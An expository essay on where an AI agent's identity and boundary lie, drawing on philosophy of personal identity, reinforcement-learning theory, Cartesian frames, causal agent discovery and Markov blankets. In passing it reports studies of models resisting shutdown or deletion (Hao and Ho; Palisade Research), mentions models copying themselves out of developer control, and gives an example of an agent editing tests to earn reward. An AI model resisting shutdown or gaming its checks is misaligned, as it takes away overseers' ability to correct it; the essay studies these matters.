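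In "Survival and Identity" (1976), David Lewis tried to preserve identity in cases where a person divides. He treats a person as a series of stages joined by continuity, as a road is a series of stretches. Two roads can share a stretch before they separate. On his view, if a person seems to divide into two, there were two people all along, who shared their earlier stages. This closely fits Chalmers's threads, because the same history passes to two successors on day 3, so there are two threads with the same beginning.

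On Lewis's account, oddly, there were already two agents on day 1 because of something the company did on day 3. Lewis reduces the oddity by counting agents that share their current stage as one, so the staff were right to say on day 1 that they had one assistant 2. Parfit and Lewis agree about what each copy inherits, and no measurement the company could make would distinguish their accounts.

Zhao and Zhao treat this as an administrative problem. If someone copies an agent's directory to two servers, both copies contain the same identifier, so it can't show which one is the continuation. In a planned move, their protocol stops the old execution before saving its state, checks the new one, and only then lets the new one act. At most one cooperating execution can act for the agent. The company could likewise declare that A is assistant 2 and B is a helper. This would settle who may act under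 the name, but B would still remember the first two days of the job as well as A does.

### Day 4: new instructions, and a merger

Suppose the company now tells copy B to stop working on the calendar and look for security flaws instead. B keeps its weights and its memory of the job, but only A keeps the original goal. The table compares each day with the one before.

| Change | Same weights? | Continuous memory? | Same goals? | Same account? |
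|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1: new model | No | Yes | Same instructions, perhaps different habits | Yes |
| Day 2: summary | Yes | Yes, if a summary is enough | Yes, if the summary includes them | Yes |
| Day 3: copy | Both copies | Both copies | Both copies | Both copies, unless one gets its own |
| Day 4: new instructions for B | Both copies | Both copies | Copy A only | As on day 3 |

B is a new agent on day 4 if we identify agents by their goals, but it is as old as A if we identify them by their memory. Zhao and Zhao's scheme treats prompts as part of the body, so new instructions alone would be an evolution of the same lineage. If another team takes charge of B and gives it a separate memory, B becomes a fork and therefore a new agent. Congdon raises a similar case against Chalmers. A user can tell a chatbot to behave as a Python interpreter and output only code, and Congdon asks whether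 the user is still talking to the same thing. By Chalmers's definition, the thread continues because the history does. That seems right for tracing where the agent's information came from, but it would be a poor guide to what the agent will do next.

Each column serves a different purpose. If an engineer finds that the retired model handled time zones badly, she needs the first column, which shows that no later work came from those weights. If the false note about the date code had entered the context before day 1, she would trace memory instead, and might find the note in both copies on day 4. Goals could matter most for an agent that acts through many instances, although Arbel and colleagues point out that goals are not reliably tied to a single model, instance or thread.

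The account is the easiest thing to check but the least informative about what has changed. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) distinguishes between what a system technically preserves, what evidence of continuity the user sees, and what the user concludes. A customer who sees the same name and chat history on day 4 may think she is dealing with Monday's assistant and have no way of knowing that its model has changed or that its memory is now a summary.

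Suppose copy B finishes and the company wants to combine the results. If an engineer merges both copies' code changes into one program, the agents remain separate. If B sends A a short report and stops, A learns some of what B knew, much as it would from a colleague. If the harness puts both full histories into one context, the resulting instance is continuous with both copies. Lewis's account extends easily to this last case. Like roads that split and rejoin, the two agents would share their later stages as well as their first ones. Zhao and Zhao's list of operations includes copying and forking but not merging, so a company that uses it would need another rule to decide which identity record and goals the merged agent inherits.

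### Candidates other than the thread

Chalmers was asking about one conversation. *The Pando Problem*, by Jan Kulveit, considers a wider range of things that could be the individual:

- One conversation, whose personality takes shape as it goes along and may change or disappear.
- One model, across all its conversations. This is probably the most common view in AI safety, where researchers ask whether a model could copy itself out of its developer's control.
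- A family of models, as long as updates keep roughly the same name and character.
- One of several characters that the same model can produce. The weights behind the polite assistant Claude could also support a sneaky character, whom Kulveit names Fraud.
- One character produced by several models, if developers train a second model on enough data about the first one's character.
- Current AI systems taken together, since they have similar training and may act in similar ways without communicating.

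Kulveit's closest human comparison for the character that moves between models is a tulku, a Tibetan lama recognized in childhood as the reincarnation of an earlier lama and raised as the same person.

On day 1, assistant 2's conversation continued with a new model. Its family also continued if the new model came from the same series, and its character continued if the new model's manner and habits were similar enough. None of these candidates for what the agent is quite describes an agent with a harness. A reader commenting on the post proposes adding one that does, an application whose parts may use different models and leave notes for their successors, and compares it to an organization.

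Kulveit advises researchers to check whether a conclusion about safety holds under each candidate, and he doesn't choose among them. For example, an engineer might say that shutting down assistant 2 removes a dangerous habit. If the habit came from the conversation, shutting down every copy of that conversation would be enough, provided the notes contained nothing that could revive it. But assistant 1 would still have the habit if it came from the weights. Checking every candidate is less satisfying than having a single answer, but for predicting the effects of an intervention it seems safer than using Chalmers's thread, which doesn't cover habits that unrelated conversations share.

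### What a model calls itself

If someone asked assistant 2 whether copy B is still the same agent, the answer would depend heavily on what the model had read. Zhao and Zhao warn that after a move, a fresh session asked who it is may give the name of its model, host or bot account, even though its identity record contains another name. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* found that agents that kept to their persona typically claimed to be the persona while also acknowledging the underlying model, so one reply can name two candidates for the agent's identity.

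Training can change the answer too. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open-weight models to identify with each of five things separately, which produced 25 variants. Each kind of training used 1,200 short dialogues. One set taught a model that it was its weights and would end when no copy of them existed. They removed statements of preference or value from the dialogues, so none said that ending would be bad.

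They then gave each variant written scenarios and asked it to choose an option. In one, a maintainer proposed to end one part of the model's deployment and leave the rest unchanged. In another, an identical deployment with the same weights, context, goal and preferences was running elsewhere, and the model had to choose whether to count it as itself.

| Trained to identify with | Rejects ending that part, compared with the untrained model | Says an identical deployment "is me" |
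|---|---|---|
| Weights | +45 percentage points | 70% |
| Running instance | +52 | 0% |
| Model family | +27 | 39% |
| Goal | +8 | 80% |
| Preferences | +24 | 83% |

Without this training, the models answered "is me" less than 1% of the time. The figure for the family group is low partly because these variants often answered that both deployments belonged to one self, which Hao and Ho coded as a no. Rejections fell in 14 of 20 comparisons for parts that a variant had not learned to identify with, so the training did not make the models resist change in general.

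The variants trained on weights usually objected to deleting their weights, but they approved their own shutdown and deletion in 74% of answers if an identical deployment would take over, and in only 18% if an unrelated one would. The untrained models approved in 47% and 58% of answers, respectively. A company using the weights-trained variants might therefore meet less resistance to retiring one copy if it first told the model that another would continue. However, the models were choosing between labeled options in imagined situations, and they might act differently during a real task.

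A prompt alone can also affect a model's behavior. Palisade Research found in 2025 that some models were more likely to interfere with a shutdown when told in the prompt that they were the only remaining copy and would never run again. The models were responding to a description that need not have been true, since the provider could have been running thousands of other copies at the time.

Self-descriptions can help an operator predict which changes a model will object to, but they are poor evidence of where the agent's boundary is. Hao and Ho tested variants of each model on the same scenarios about the same kind of deployment, and the variants differed on what "I" referred to because they had learned different definitions. Self-descriptions are also limited as predictors, since the untrained models almost never called an identical deployment "me" but approved copying their own deployment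 in 15% of answers and an unrelated one in none.

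## What changes in the theory when the boundary is moved?

Suppose the company wants to know whether assistant 2 works as well as it could. A standard way to answer this in reinforcement learning is to compare the reward an agent earns with the most any agent could earn in the same environment. But what counts as the same environment depends on where the agent ends, so redrawing the boundary can change the answer even if the software stays the same.

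### Control and knowledge

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, puts the boundary at the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge. A Rubik's Cube is part of the environment even if we know exactly how it works, and we may still be unable to solve it.

This convention usually puts the boundary inside the body of a robot or an animal. Even a robot's motors are outside the boundary, because its program can signal a motor but can't guarantee that the motor will turn. Similarly, a language model can request a command, but the harness may refuse to run it.

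Sutton and Barto also place the calculation of the reward outside the agent, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. Suppose assistant 2 earned a reward for each test that its fix passed. If it could edit the tests, it could earn the full reward without fixing anything, and a diagram that showed the tests as part of the environment would be wrong. The convention is therefore partly an instruction to designers about what to keep out of the agent's reach.

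Like CoALA's controllability test, this rule puts the shared notes outside assistant 2 and, read literally, the hosted model's weights too. It also works only once someone has specified the controller. Sutton and Barto say that the boundary can sit in different places for different purposes, and that many agents may be operating in one complicated robot.

An agent's control can also grow. *The Agent-Environment Boundary* (Gupta, 2024) suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can shift as an agent gains control and understanding of its environment. The cube shows how this might work. A beginner's actions are single turns, and she observes the pattern on the top face. Once she has learned enough sequences of turns, she can produce that pattern at will, and "complete the top face" becomes one of her actions. Voyager's library of Minecraft programs extends its actions in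 a similar way. So although knowledge and control differ at any given moment, an agent can turn knowledge into control over time.

### The same program with two best scores

A value function gives the total reward an agent can expect from a situation onward, with later rewards usually counting less. It can also give the expected total for taking a particular action in that situation. These totals depend on the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. The optimal value function assumes the best policy.

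Nan Jiang's *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) points out that the optimal value function depends on where we draw the boundary. His example is a program that learns to play Atari games and shrinks each screen image before passing it to a neural network. We can treat the shrinking as the last thing the environment does or the first thing the agent does. The program runs identically either way, but the optimal values will generally differ, because the best possible player of the full-size game may see details that the small image loses.

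A simpler example shows the arithmetic. Suppose an agent answers questions and earns 1 for each right answer. It can answer from memory, which is free and right 75% of the time, or look the answer up, which costs 0.1 and is always right. To save money, someone adds a filter that picks 20% of the requested lookups at random and turns them into free answers from memory. The agent requests a lookup every time, so its average reward is

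0.8 × (1 − 0.1) + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.87.

| | Filter in the environment | Filter in the agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the lookup action is | A request that the filter may change | A lookup that really happens |
| Value of answering from memory | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Value of choosing lookup | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Best possible average | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Average the agent earns | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The agent is optimal if the filter counts as part of the environment. If the filter counts as part of the agent, the agent falls 0.03 short of the best possible score, because it answers from memory a fifth of the time when it should have looked the answer up. The program's answers and average reward are the same in both cases.

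The best action can also change. Suppose the filter catches 70% of lookups and still charges for them. If the filter is in the environment, choosing lookup is worth 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.725, so the agent would do better to answer from memory. If the filter is in the agent, a lookup is still worth 0.90 and remains the best action.

Jiang lists the quantities that depend on the boundary, including the value functions, the optimal policy and the best possible return. The average return of a fixed policy from the usual starting conditions stays the same wherever the boundary is drawn, and anyone can estimate it by running the system many times, without deciding which parts are the agent.

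### What the learning program notices

Many learning algorithms also behave the same wherever we draw the boundary. Fitted Q-iteration, which Jiang studies in detail, repeatedly adjusts its value estimates to fit a set of recorded actions and rewards. It uses each recorded situation only to compute that situation's estimated value, which is the same whether the shrinking step belongs to the agent or to the environment.

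Moving the boundary can still change the guarantees that theorists prove about an algorithm. Jiang imagines two equally likely situations in which the only available action earns 1 and 0 respectively. The learner can't tell them apart, so it estimates 0.5 for both, and it earns 0.5 on average wherever the boundary is drawn. If the boundary hides the difference between the situations, the estimate is exactly right, and a standard theorem guarantees an average reward of 0.5. If the boundary reveals the difference, the estimate is wrong for both situations, and the same theorem guarantees only 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5, which is uninformative because no reward is below 0.

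Jiang responds by proving guarantees for fitted Q-iteration that hold for every boundary. He doesn't want theorists to give up the older kind of analysis, which is mathematically easier.

Methods that return to an earlier state are an exception. Tree search tries several sequences of actions from the current state before choosing one, so it must be able to return to that state. In a video game, it could restore the computer's whole memory, including the state of the random number generator, so the same "random" events follow each time. Or it could replay the same actions and observations from the start, in which case later random events can differ. The two methods restore different states, so the search may recommend different actions. A coding agent that rolls back its machine to test several fixes faces similar choices, such as whether to roll back the shared notes too.

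A badly chosen boundary can also make an expert useless as a teacher. In a game based on one of Jiang's examples, a player's early moves set the chance, between 50% and 100%, that a ball ends up under the left cup. The player then points to a cup and wins if the ball is there. A learner that can't see the ball should make the left cup as likely as possible and then point to it. An expert that can see through the cups wins every time, so it has no reason to make good early moves, and the learner gains nothing by copying the moves it does make. The expert is optimal only for a boundary that lets through information the learner never gets.

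### Another agent as part of the environment

The two assistants raise the same issue, because a description of assistant 2 can treat assistant 1 as part of its environment. Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, shows that this loses nothing as long as the other agent's policy stays fixed during an episode (one run of the task). Applied to the assistants, the calculation averages over what assistant 1 might do:

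Pₑ(s′ | s, a₂) = Σ P(s′ | s, a₂, a₁) πₑ(a₁ | s).

Here s is the current state, s′ is the next state, a₁ and a₂ are the assistants' actions, and πₑ is assistant 1's policy in episode e. The sum runs over every a₁. The resulting single-agent problem gives assistant 2 the same probabilities and expected reward as the original two-agent problem.

The difference appears when assistant 1 learns. P, the rules of the whole system, stays the same, but Pₑ changes whenever πₑ does. Suppose a correct fix earns a reward of 1, and assistant 2 can either act on a note immediately or check it first, which reduces the reward by 0.2. If 90% of the notes are right, acting immediately is worth 0.9 and checking is worth 0.8. If assistant 1 then picks up a bad habit and only 60% of its notes are right, the value of acting immediately drops to 0.6, so assistant 2 should start checking. From assistant 2's side,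 the world has changed, but if we draw the boundary around both assistants, the world is the same and part of the agent has got worse.

Malenfant also asks how long a useful routine survives while other agents learn. In a game with a locked door, for example, nearly every successful run might include finding the key, reaching the door and opening it, in that order. Let c₀ be the share of successful runs that contain the routine at the start, p₀ the initial chance of success, and ε the largest change that the other agents' learning has made to the probability of any set of runs. As long as ε is less than p₀c₀, the share is still at least c₀ − ε/p₀. If the routine initially appeared in 95% of successful runs, half of all runs initially succeeded, and ε is 0.05, the routine must still appear in at least 85% of successful runs.

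If the other agents learn half as fast, the guaranteed lifetime of a routine therefore roughly doubles. Malenfant solved an artificial corridor task exactly, and the result fits this pattern almost perfectly. The evidence from partners that actually learn is much weaker, because it comes from an exploratory reanalysis of eight pairings.

### Is being an agent relative too?

Value functions assume there is an agent, but Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system is an agent is itself relative to a reference frame, meaning a set of choices someone makes before testing the system. They adapt a definition by Xabier Barandiaran and others that requires an agent to have four properties, and they argue that each property needs its own choice.

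An agent must be an individual, separate from its surroundings. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of her or part of her surroundings, depending on what she is doing with it. Abel and colleagues also cite Jiang's results as evidence that the choice of boundary affects important quantities.

An agent must also be the source of its own actions. A bird flapping its wings meets this condition, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball does not. For this condition, Abel and colleagues rely on a method that detects agents by causal experiment. Whether the method detects an agent can depend on which plausible set of variables is chosen.

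An agent also needs goals, but any system with outputs can look as if it has one. We could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° has the goal of doing so, and that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. Researchers who try to infer rewards from behavior face a precise version of this problem. If every outcome has a reward of zero, all actions are equally good, so this reward is consistent with any behavior. To rule it out, researchers need a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations. Daniel Dennett proposed asking whether it is useful to explain the system by its goals.

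Finally, an agent must adapt. A fixed rule that gives one action for each input adapts if that means changing its output when the input changes, but not if it means changing how it responds to the same input. A language model with frozen weights could likewise count as adaptive or not, depending on which meaning is used.

Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is philosophical, with no formal proof or mathematical definition of a frame. They also leave open how to choose a frame. They call the choices arbitrary, but their argument doesn't show that all frames are equally good.

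A test may need a frame and still give the same result in every reasonable one. We can't state a length without a unit, but a bus is longer than a bicycle in any unit. An agent needs all four properties, so if a rock is not the source of its actions in any plausible frame, it isn't an agent in any plausible frame. The argument also depends on the word "plausible", which Abel and colleagues apply to both boundaries and causal variables. The word would be unnecessary if all frames were equally good.

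People who use different frames can still be wrong about the facts. Someone should predict an average reward of 0.87 whether she puts the lookup filter in the agent or in the environment. If she leaves the filter out altogether, she will predict 0.90, and her prediction will not match the records.

Dennett's test of usefulness also separates good frames from bad ones. If we say a working thermostat has the goal of keeping the room at 20°, we can predict that it will turn on the heating when someone opens a window. Saying that a rock wants to roll downhill adds nothing to what we can already predict from gravity. Usefulness depends on what someone is trying to do, so the test won't pick out one best frame for everybody. An engineer who can change the agent's prompt but not the filter should probably put the filter in the environment, because she will then see that she has nothing left to gain.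 Her manager, who could remove the filter, should put it in the agent, because the missing 0.03 shows up in that frame.

### Two frames for the two assistants

If people need different boundaries for different purposes, a way to move between them would help. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) provides one. A Cartesian frame has three parts: a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function from A × E to W, a set of possible worlds, that gives the world resulting from each pair of options. We can write a frame as a table with the agent's options as rows and the environment's as columns.

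In a simplified version of the broken calendar case, the fault is in either the date code or the export code. Assistant 1 can write a note with its guess that the fault is in the date code, or with the steps that cause the crash. Assistant 2 can edit the code named in the note, or follow the steps in the note to find the fault. If the note doesn't contain what assistant 2 needs, the program keeps crashing.

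If assistant 2 is the agent, then assistant 1's note is part of the environment:

| Assistant 2's options | Guess, date fault | Guess, export fault | Steps, date fault | Steps, export fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the blamed code | Fixed | Calendar breaks | Still crashes | Still crashes |
| Follow the steps | Still crashes | Still crashes | Fixed | Fixed |

If the two assistants together are the agent, only the location of the fault remains outside:

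| The pair's options | Date fault | Export fault |
|---|---|---|
| Guess, then edit | Fixed | Calendar breaks |
| Guess, then follow steps | Still crashes | Still crashes |
| List steps, then edit | Still crashes | Still crashes |
| List steps, then follow them | Fixed | Fixed |

Both tables contain the same eight outcomes, but they differ in what the agent can guarantee. Assistant 2 can't guarantee a fix on its own, because the result of either option depends on the note. The pair can guarantee a fix by listing the steps and following them.

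Garrabrant and colleagues call the move from the second table to the first externalizing, and the reverse internalizing. More generally, let X, Y and Z be sets of options. Externalizing turns a frame whose agent chooses from X × Y, with Z as its environment, into one whose agent chooses only from Y, with X × Z as its environment. They compare this to describing a match from the point of view of one player, whose environment includes her teammates and the other side. In their terms, assistant 2 is a multiplicative subagent of the pair.

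Garrabrant and colleagues define an additive subagent as one that faces the same environment with fewer options, and they call restricting an agent's options in this way "committing". If the company forbade guesses in the notes, the pair would lose the first two rows of the second table, and the calendar could no longer break.

They also treat two options as the same if both lead to the same world whatever the environment does. The two middle rows of the second table are identical, so the pair has only three distinct options. The last two columns of the first table match because the location of the fault makes no difference once the note lists the steps.

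These tables help explain Jiang's result. Whatever is inside the boundary counts as something the agent could have chosen differently. When we move the filter into the agent, we start comparing the agent with one that never filters, so the best possible score rises from 0.87 to 0.90. But a frame alone can't represent these averages, because it has no probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues leave the addition of probabilities to future work.

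We also can't use the framework to determine whether the pair is an agent, because it assumes that an agent can freely choose among its options. In the company, each assistant's harness calls the model separately, and nothing chooses a row for both. The second table shows what the assistants could achieve if something coordinated them, which may be a good reason to add a coordinator but isn't evidence that one exists.

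### The objection from embedded agency

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) objects that traditional models of rational action treat the agent as cleanly separated from its environment. An embedded agent is part of the world it acts on, and other things in that world can change it.

The problem is easy to see in language agents because their parts are ordinary files and programs. The formal definition of an agent as a function from histories to actions requires a next action after every history, but assistant 2 would have none if it ran a command that deleted its own harness. The definition also allows the environment to affect the agent only through observations. When the provider retired the old model, however, assistant 2 began to respond differently to the same history without having observed anything.

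Moving the harness and the weights into the environment would fix the definition. But if we moved out every part that something outside the agent can change, nothing would be left in the agent to choose an action.

Garrabrant presents his frames partly as an answer to such problems. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* criticizes older models for treating agent and environment as basic units with a simple, stable relation between them, and for offering no way to switch to a different division. Frames do solve the problem of the deleted harness. They have no time steps, so "delete the harness" can be an option like any other, leading to a world in which assistant 2 stops working.

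The replaced model is harder to handle. Each frame still divides the world sharply into agent and environment, and every option of the agent must lead to some world when paired with every option of the environment. Suppose one of assistant 2's options is to ask an engineer before each deletion, and one of the environment's options is to replace the model with another that never asks. No world fits both options. We could change the first option to "ask for as long as the old model is running", which is compatible with the replacement. But this gives the agent less control, much as Sutton and Barto's robot controls only the signal to its motors and not the movement.

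A sharp boundary is therefore an approximation, and it gets worse the more often something outside changes the agent other than through its observations. Such changes almost never happen to a chess engine on its own computer during a game. But Assistant 2's provider could replace its model during a job, and the assistant's own commands might alter the files it runs on.

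## Can agents be found by causal experiments or statistics?

Cartesian frames describe an agent after someone has decided where it ends. Some researchers have hoped to find that boundary from evidence, either by changing something in a system and watching what adapts, or by measuring which of its parts are statistically independent.

### Systems that would act differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its prices to maximize profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it would stay that size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

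Under an earlier definition by Laurent Orseau and others, a system is an agent if an objective gives a short description of its behavior. Kenton and colleagues object that this definition depends only on what the system actually does, so it may count the rock as an agent. There is also little behavior to describe when a system makes just one choice between two options.

Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and goes left or right. Ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

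0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

compared with 0.30 if it chooses left. If someone changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, these figures swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will choose left.

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from A to B if changing A would change B while everything else in the diagram stayed fixed. In the mouse's graph, one arrow runs from its choice to its position, and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese. An intervention sets a variable from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it, as when someone picks up the mouse and puts it on the left square.

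Kenton and colleagues give each ordinary variable a mechanism variable, which specifies how the ordinary variable depends on the ones pointing to it. The mechanism of the mouse's position is its chance of slipping, and the mechanism of its choice is its decision rule. Causal models usually assume that changing one mechanism leaves the others alone. This assumption is false for the mouse, because moving the cheese changes its decision rule.

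The mouse can adapt to a change only if it can find out about it, and a single change made after the mouse has chosen gives it no chance to do so. Kenton and colleagues therefore imagine changing the ice or the cheese for a long series of trials and measuring the mouse's decision rule after it has finished learning.

### From experiments to a list of agents

Kenton and colleagues give three algorithms:

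1. Algorithm 1 draws the causal graph, including the mechanisms. For each pair of variables, it holds all the others fixed, varies one of the pair and checks whether the other changes. It then marks some arrows between mechanisms as "terminal", which means that the adapting variable responds to something valued for its own sake. The arrow from the cheese to the mouse's decision rule is terminal. The arrow from the ice is not, because the mouse would ignore the ice if its position had no effect on whether it got the cheese.
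2. Algorithm 2 finds the agents. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility (something an agent pursues) if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent, and all other variables are chance.
3. Algorithm 3 works backwards. It starts with a game graph, a diagram that already labels the decisions and utilities, and works out which mechanisms should respond to which.

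Algorithm 1 uses two further experiments to check that an arrow is terminal. The decision rule must still respond when the valued variable has no effect on anything later, and it must stop responding when the decision has no effect on anything.

The main theorem guarantees that Algorithms 1 and 2 together recover the correct game graph, given five assumptions:

- Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to a single agent and contains at least one of each.
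- Agents respond optimally to every intervention and to one another's decision rules.
- An agent with several equally good rules always picks among them in the same order.
- Only decisions have mechanisms that terminal arrows enter.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

Algorithms 2 and 3 translate between the two kinds of graph. Two more theorems show that Algorithm 2 reverses Algorithm 3, and that Algorithm 3 reverses Algorithm 2 if every mechanism that adapts does so for the sake of some utility.

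No real experimenter could make every change that the last assumption requires. Kenton and colleagues say that weaker conditions, such as some intervention changing the agent's best policy, are enough to detect a decision, but the algorithm may then also report decisions that aren't there.

### Reversing the evaluator's verdict

Sumers and colleagues would decide whether a proposer and an evaluator are one agent by asking if the developer designed them for each other. Kenton and colleagues look at what each part does when its effects change.

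Suppose assistant 2 contains two separately trained models, a proposer and an evaluator. For each bug, the proposer selects either the date code or the export code. The evaluator then outputs "keep" or "swap", and the harness edits the selected code after "keep" and the other code after "swap". The bug report points to the right code 80% of the time. At first, the proposer selects the code the report points to and the evaluator always outputs "keep", so 80% of the fixes work.

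An engineer now reverses the harness's rule, so that "keep" leads it to edit the other code. The company retrains both models together and rewards both when a fix works. There are four simple outcomes:

| Proposer | Evaluator | Fixes that work after the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Names the code the report points to | Always answers "keep" | 20% |
| Names the code the report points to | Always answers "swap" | 80% |
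| Names the other code | Always answers "keep" | 80% |
| Names the other code | Always answers "swap" | 20% |

Either model can restore the success rate by changing its rule, as long as the other doesn't change. If only the evaluator changes during joint training, the proposer may still have been able to adapt but learned more slowly than the evaluator.

Algorithm 1 avoids the problem by holding one model's rule fixed while the other adapts. The evaluator switches to "swap" when the proposer is fixed, and the proposer switches to the other code when the evaluator is fixed. Both models therefore make decisions. Because they pursue the same utility, Algorithm 2 assigns them to one agent.

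This grouping is less convincing than the finding that both models adapt. Kenton and colleagues discuss a person and a robot that share a utility, although only the person knows exactly what she prefers. Algorithm 2 counts the pair as one agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this a mistake and hope to change the grouping rule. The case violates their first assumption. By the same rule, the proposer and the evaluator would be one agent even if different companies ran them.

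### Two models with different rewards

Kenton and colleagues also apply their method to actor-critic learning, a standard setup where an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts the reward for each possible action. They model the actor as maximizing Y, the critic's prediction for the chosen action, and the critic as maximizing −(R − Y)², where R is the actual reward. The critic therefore does best when its prediction is exact.

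The company could train its two models this way. The evaluator would try to predict how often each fix passes the tests, and the proposer would pick the fix with the higher predicted rate. Suppose the date fix passes 80% of the time and the export fix 50%, until a change to the program lowers the date fix's rate to 30%. If the evaluator is held fixed, the proposer keeps picking the date fix because its score is still higher. If the evaluator can learn, it lowers that score and the proposer switches. The proposer therefore adapts to the change only through the evaluator's scores. The two models pursue different utilities, so Algorithm 2 finds two agents.

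Under these rewards, the models might not adapt to the engineer's reversal. If the harness applied its rule after the tests had run, neither model's reward would depend on which fix finally went into the program.

Kenton and colleagues also show a coarser graph of the actor-critic system that includes only the action, the state and the reward. It has one agent, and they regard it as an accurate description of the same system. They warn against a third graph, in which the critic is an agent and the actor is not, because it wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence the state or the reward. So some ways of dividing up the system are mistakes, but the method allows it to be described as either one agent or two.

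*A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses a convention instead of an experiment. It counts a language model that judges or verifies an agent's work as part of the environment, on the grounds that the model's outputs don't depend on the agent. This works for an evaluator that somebody else trained and froze, but less well when the agent and evaluator are trained together, because the agent's behavior then affects what the evaluator learns.

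### The same experiment with frozen weights

The two models' weights stay fixed after deployment. If the engineer reverses the rule and neither model receives any sign of the change, both behave as before. Neither is then an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. They say the same of most reinforcement learning policies after training, though they count the training process as an agent.

Similarly, an existing thermostat won't adapt if someone modifies the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. The two frozen models could likewise belong to a larger agent that includes the company's training process.

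Language models can also adapt through their context. Suppose the harness shows only the evaluator whether each earlier fix worked. After several failures, the evaluator might start answering "swap". If the harness sent the results only to the proposer, the proposer might adapt instead. If it sent them to both, they might switch at the same time and keep failing. The weights are the same in all three cases, so which model counts as an agent depends on where the harness sends the results.

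It is debatable whether this changes a model's policy, since the function from contexts to outputs stays the same. An appendix to *Discovering Agents* discusses a comparable case, a bandit algorithm that repeatedly chooses among several options and receives a reward each time. Its code is fixed, but its choice in round 2 depends on what happened in round 1. Kenton and colleagues treat this dependence as part of how the decision rule adapts, and they count the algorithm as an agent.

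By this reasoning, the evaluator is an agent if we treat each bug as a separate decision and earlier results as the way it learns about the change, but not if we treat the whole session as a single decision, because its rule then stays the same throughout. The result also depends on the experiment's length. A test that stopped after one bug would show no adaptation, while in a longer one adaptation might appear and then disappear when the harness compacted the context and dropped the earlier results.

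A model might also fail to adapt because it misunderstood the results. The theorem assumes that agents respond optimally, so a negative result could mean either that the system isn't an agent or that it is bad at the task.

### What the experimenter has to supply

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their labels depend on which variables someone includes, and they compare this to choosing a frame. Suppose a blueprint determines how a factory builds a thermometer, and the thermometer's design determines whether its readings are correct. With all three variables in the graph, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while leaving out correctness instead makes the thermometer the utility.

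The notes store's label could change in the same way. Suppose assistant 1 has learned to write notes that help assistant 2 fix bugs. If the graph includes assistant 1's choice of what to write, the store only saves what it receives, so its contents are a chance variable. If we leave that choice out, the contents still adapt to whatever assistant 2 needs, and the algorithm would label them a decision.

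Even with the right variables, the method doesn't settle whether the store is inside assistant 2, because Algorithm 2 assigns only decisions and utilities to agents and leaves chance variables unassigned. The algorithm can also miss an agent whose choices affect its own utility only by shaping how another agent learns to behave. The experiments can find which of the listed variables adapt, and for what, but the experimenter has to choose the list and the timescale.

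### What a Markov blanket separates

A Markov blanket divides a system according to the statistical relationships among its variables. Judea Pearl introduced the idea in 1988 for networks of uncertain variables. A variable's blanket is a set of other variables whose values, once known, leave nothing more to learn about that variable from the rest of the network.

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) adapts one of Pearl's examples. A burglar or a cat can cause movement in a house, and either the movement or a power surge can set off an alarm. Two neighbors phone the owner when they hear the alarm. Once she knows about the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the surge, the phone calls tell her nothing more about whether something moved. Those four variables are the movement's Markov blanket.

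If μ stands for the variables inside a system, η for those outside and b for the blanket, *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics* gives the condition as

p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) p(μ | b).

Someone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by observing the outside, or about the outside by observing the inside. One of the paper's examples is a bacterium, whose blanket includes its cell membrane.

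Karl Friston made blankets central to the free energy principle, a mathematical framework in which living things maintain themselves by minimizing free energy. *Markov Blankets in the Brain* (2020) describes the usual division of a blanket into sensory states, which affect the inside but aren't affected by it, and active states, which affect the outside but aren't affected by it. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, argue that every living system has a blanket and that blankets can contain smaller ones, from whole organisms down to cells. *Multiscale integration* presents blankets as a principled way to tell what belongs to a system. If that were true of software as well, we might find a language agent's boundary by looking for its blanket.

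### The notes store as a blanket

Suppose the two assistants influence each other only through the notes store. Assistant 1 suspects the date code half the time and the export code the other half. In 90% of cases, it names the code it suspects in its note, and in the other 10% it names the other code. Assistant 2 edits the code named in the note 80% of the time and the other code 20% of the time.

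Without seeing the note, we would expect assistant 1 to suspect the date code in half of cases and assistant 2 to edit it in half. If these were independent, both would happen in 25% of cases. In fact, both happen in

0.5 × (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.37,

or 37% of cases. But if we know that the note blames the date code, the chance of both is exactly 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, the product of the separate chances. The note satisfies the formula, so it is a blanket between the assistants.

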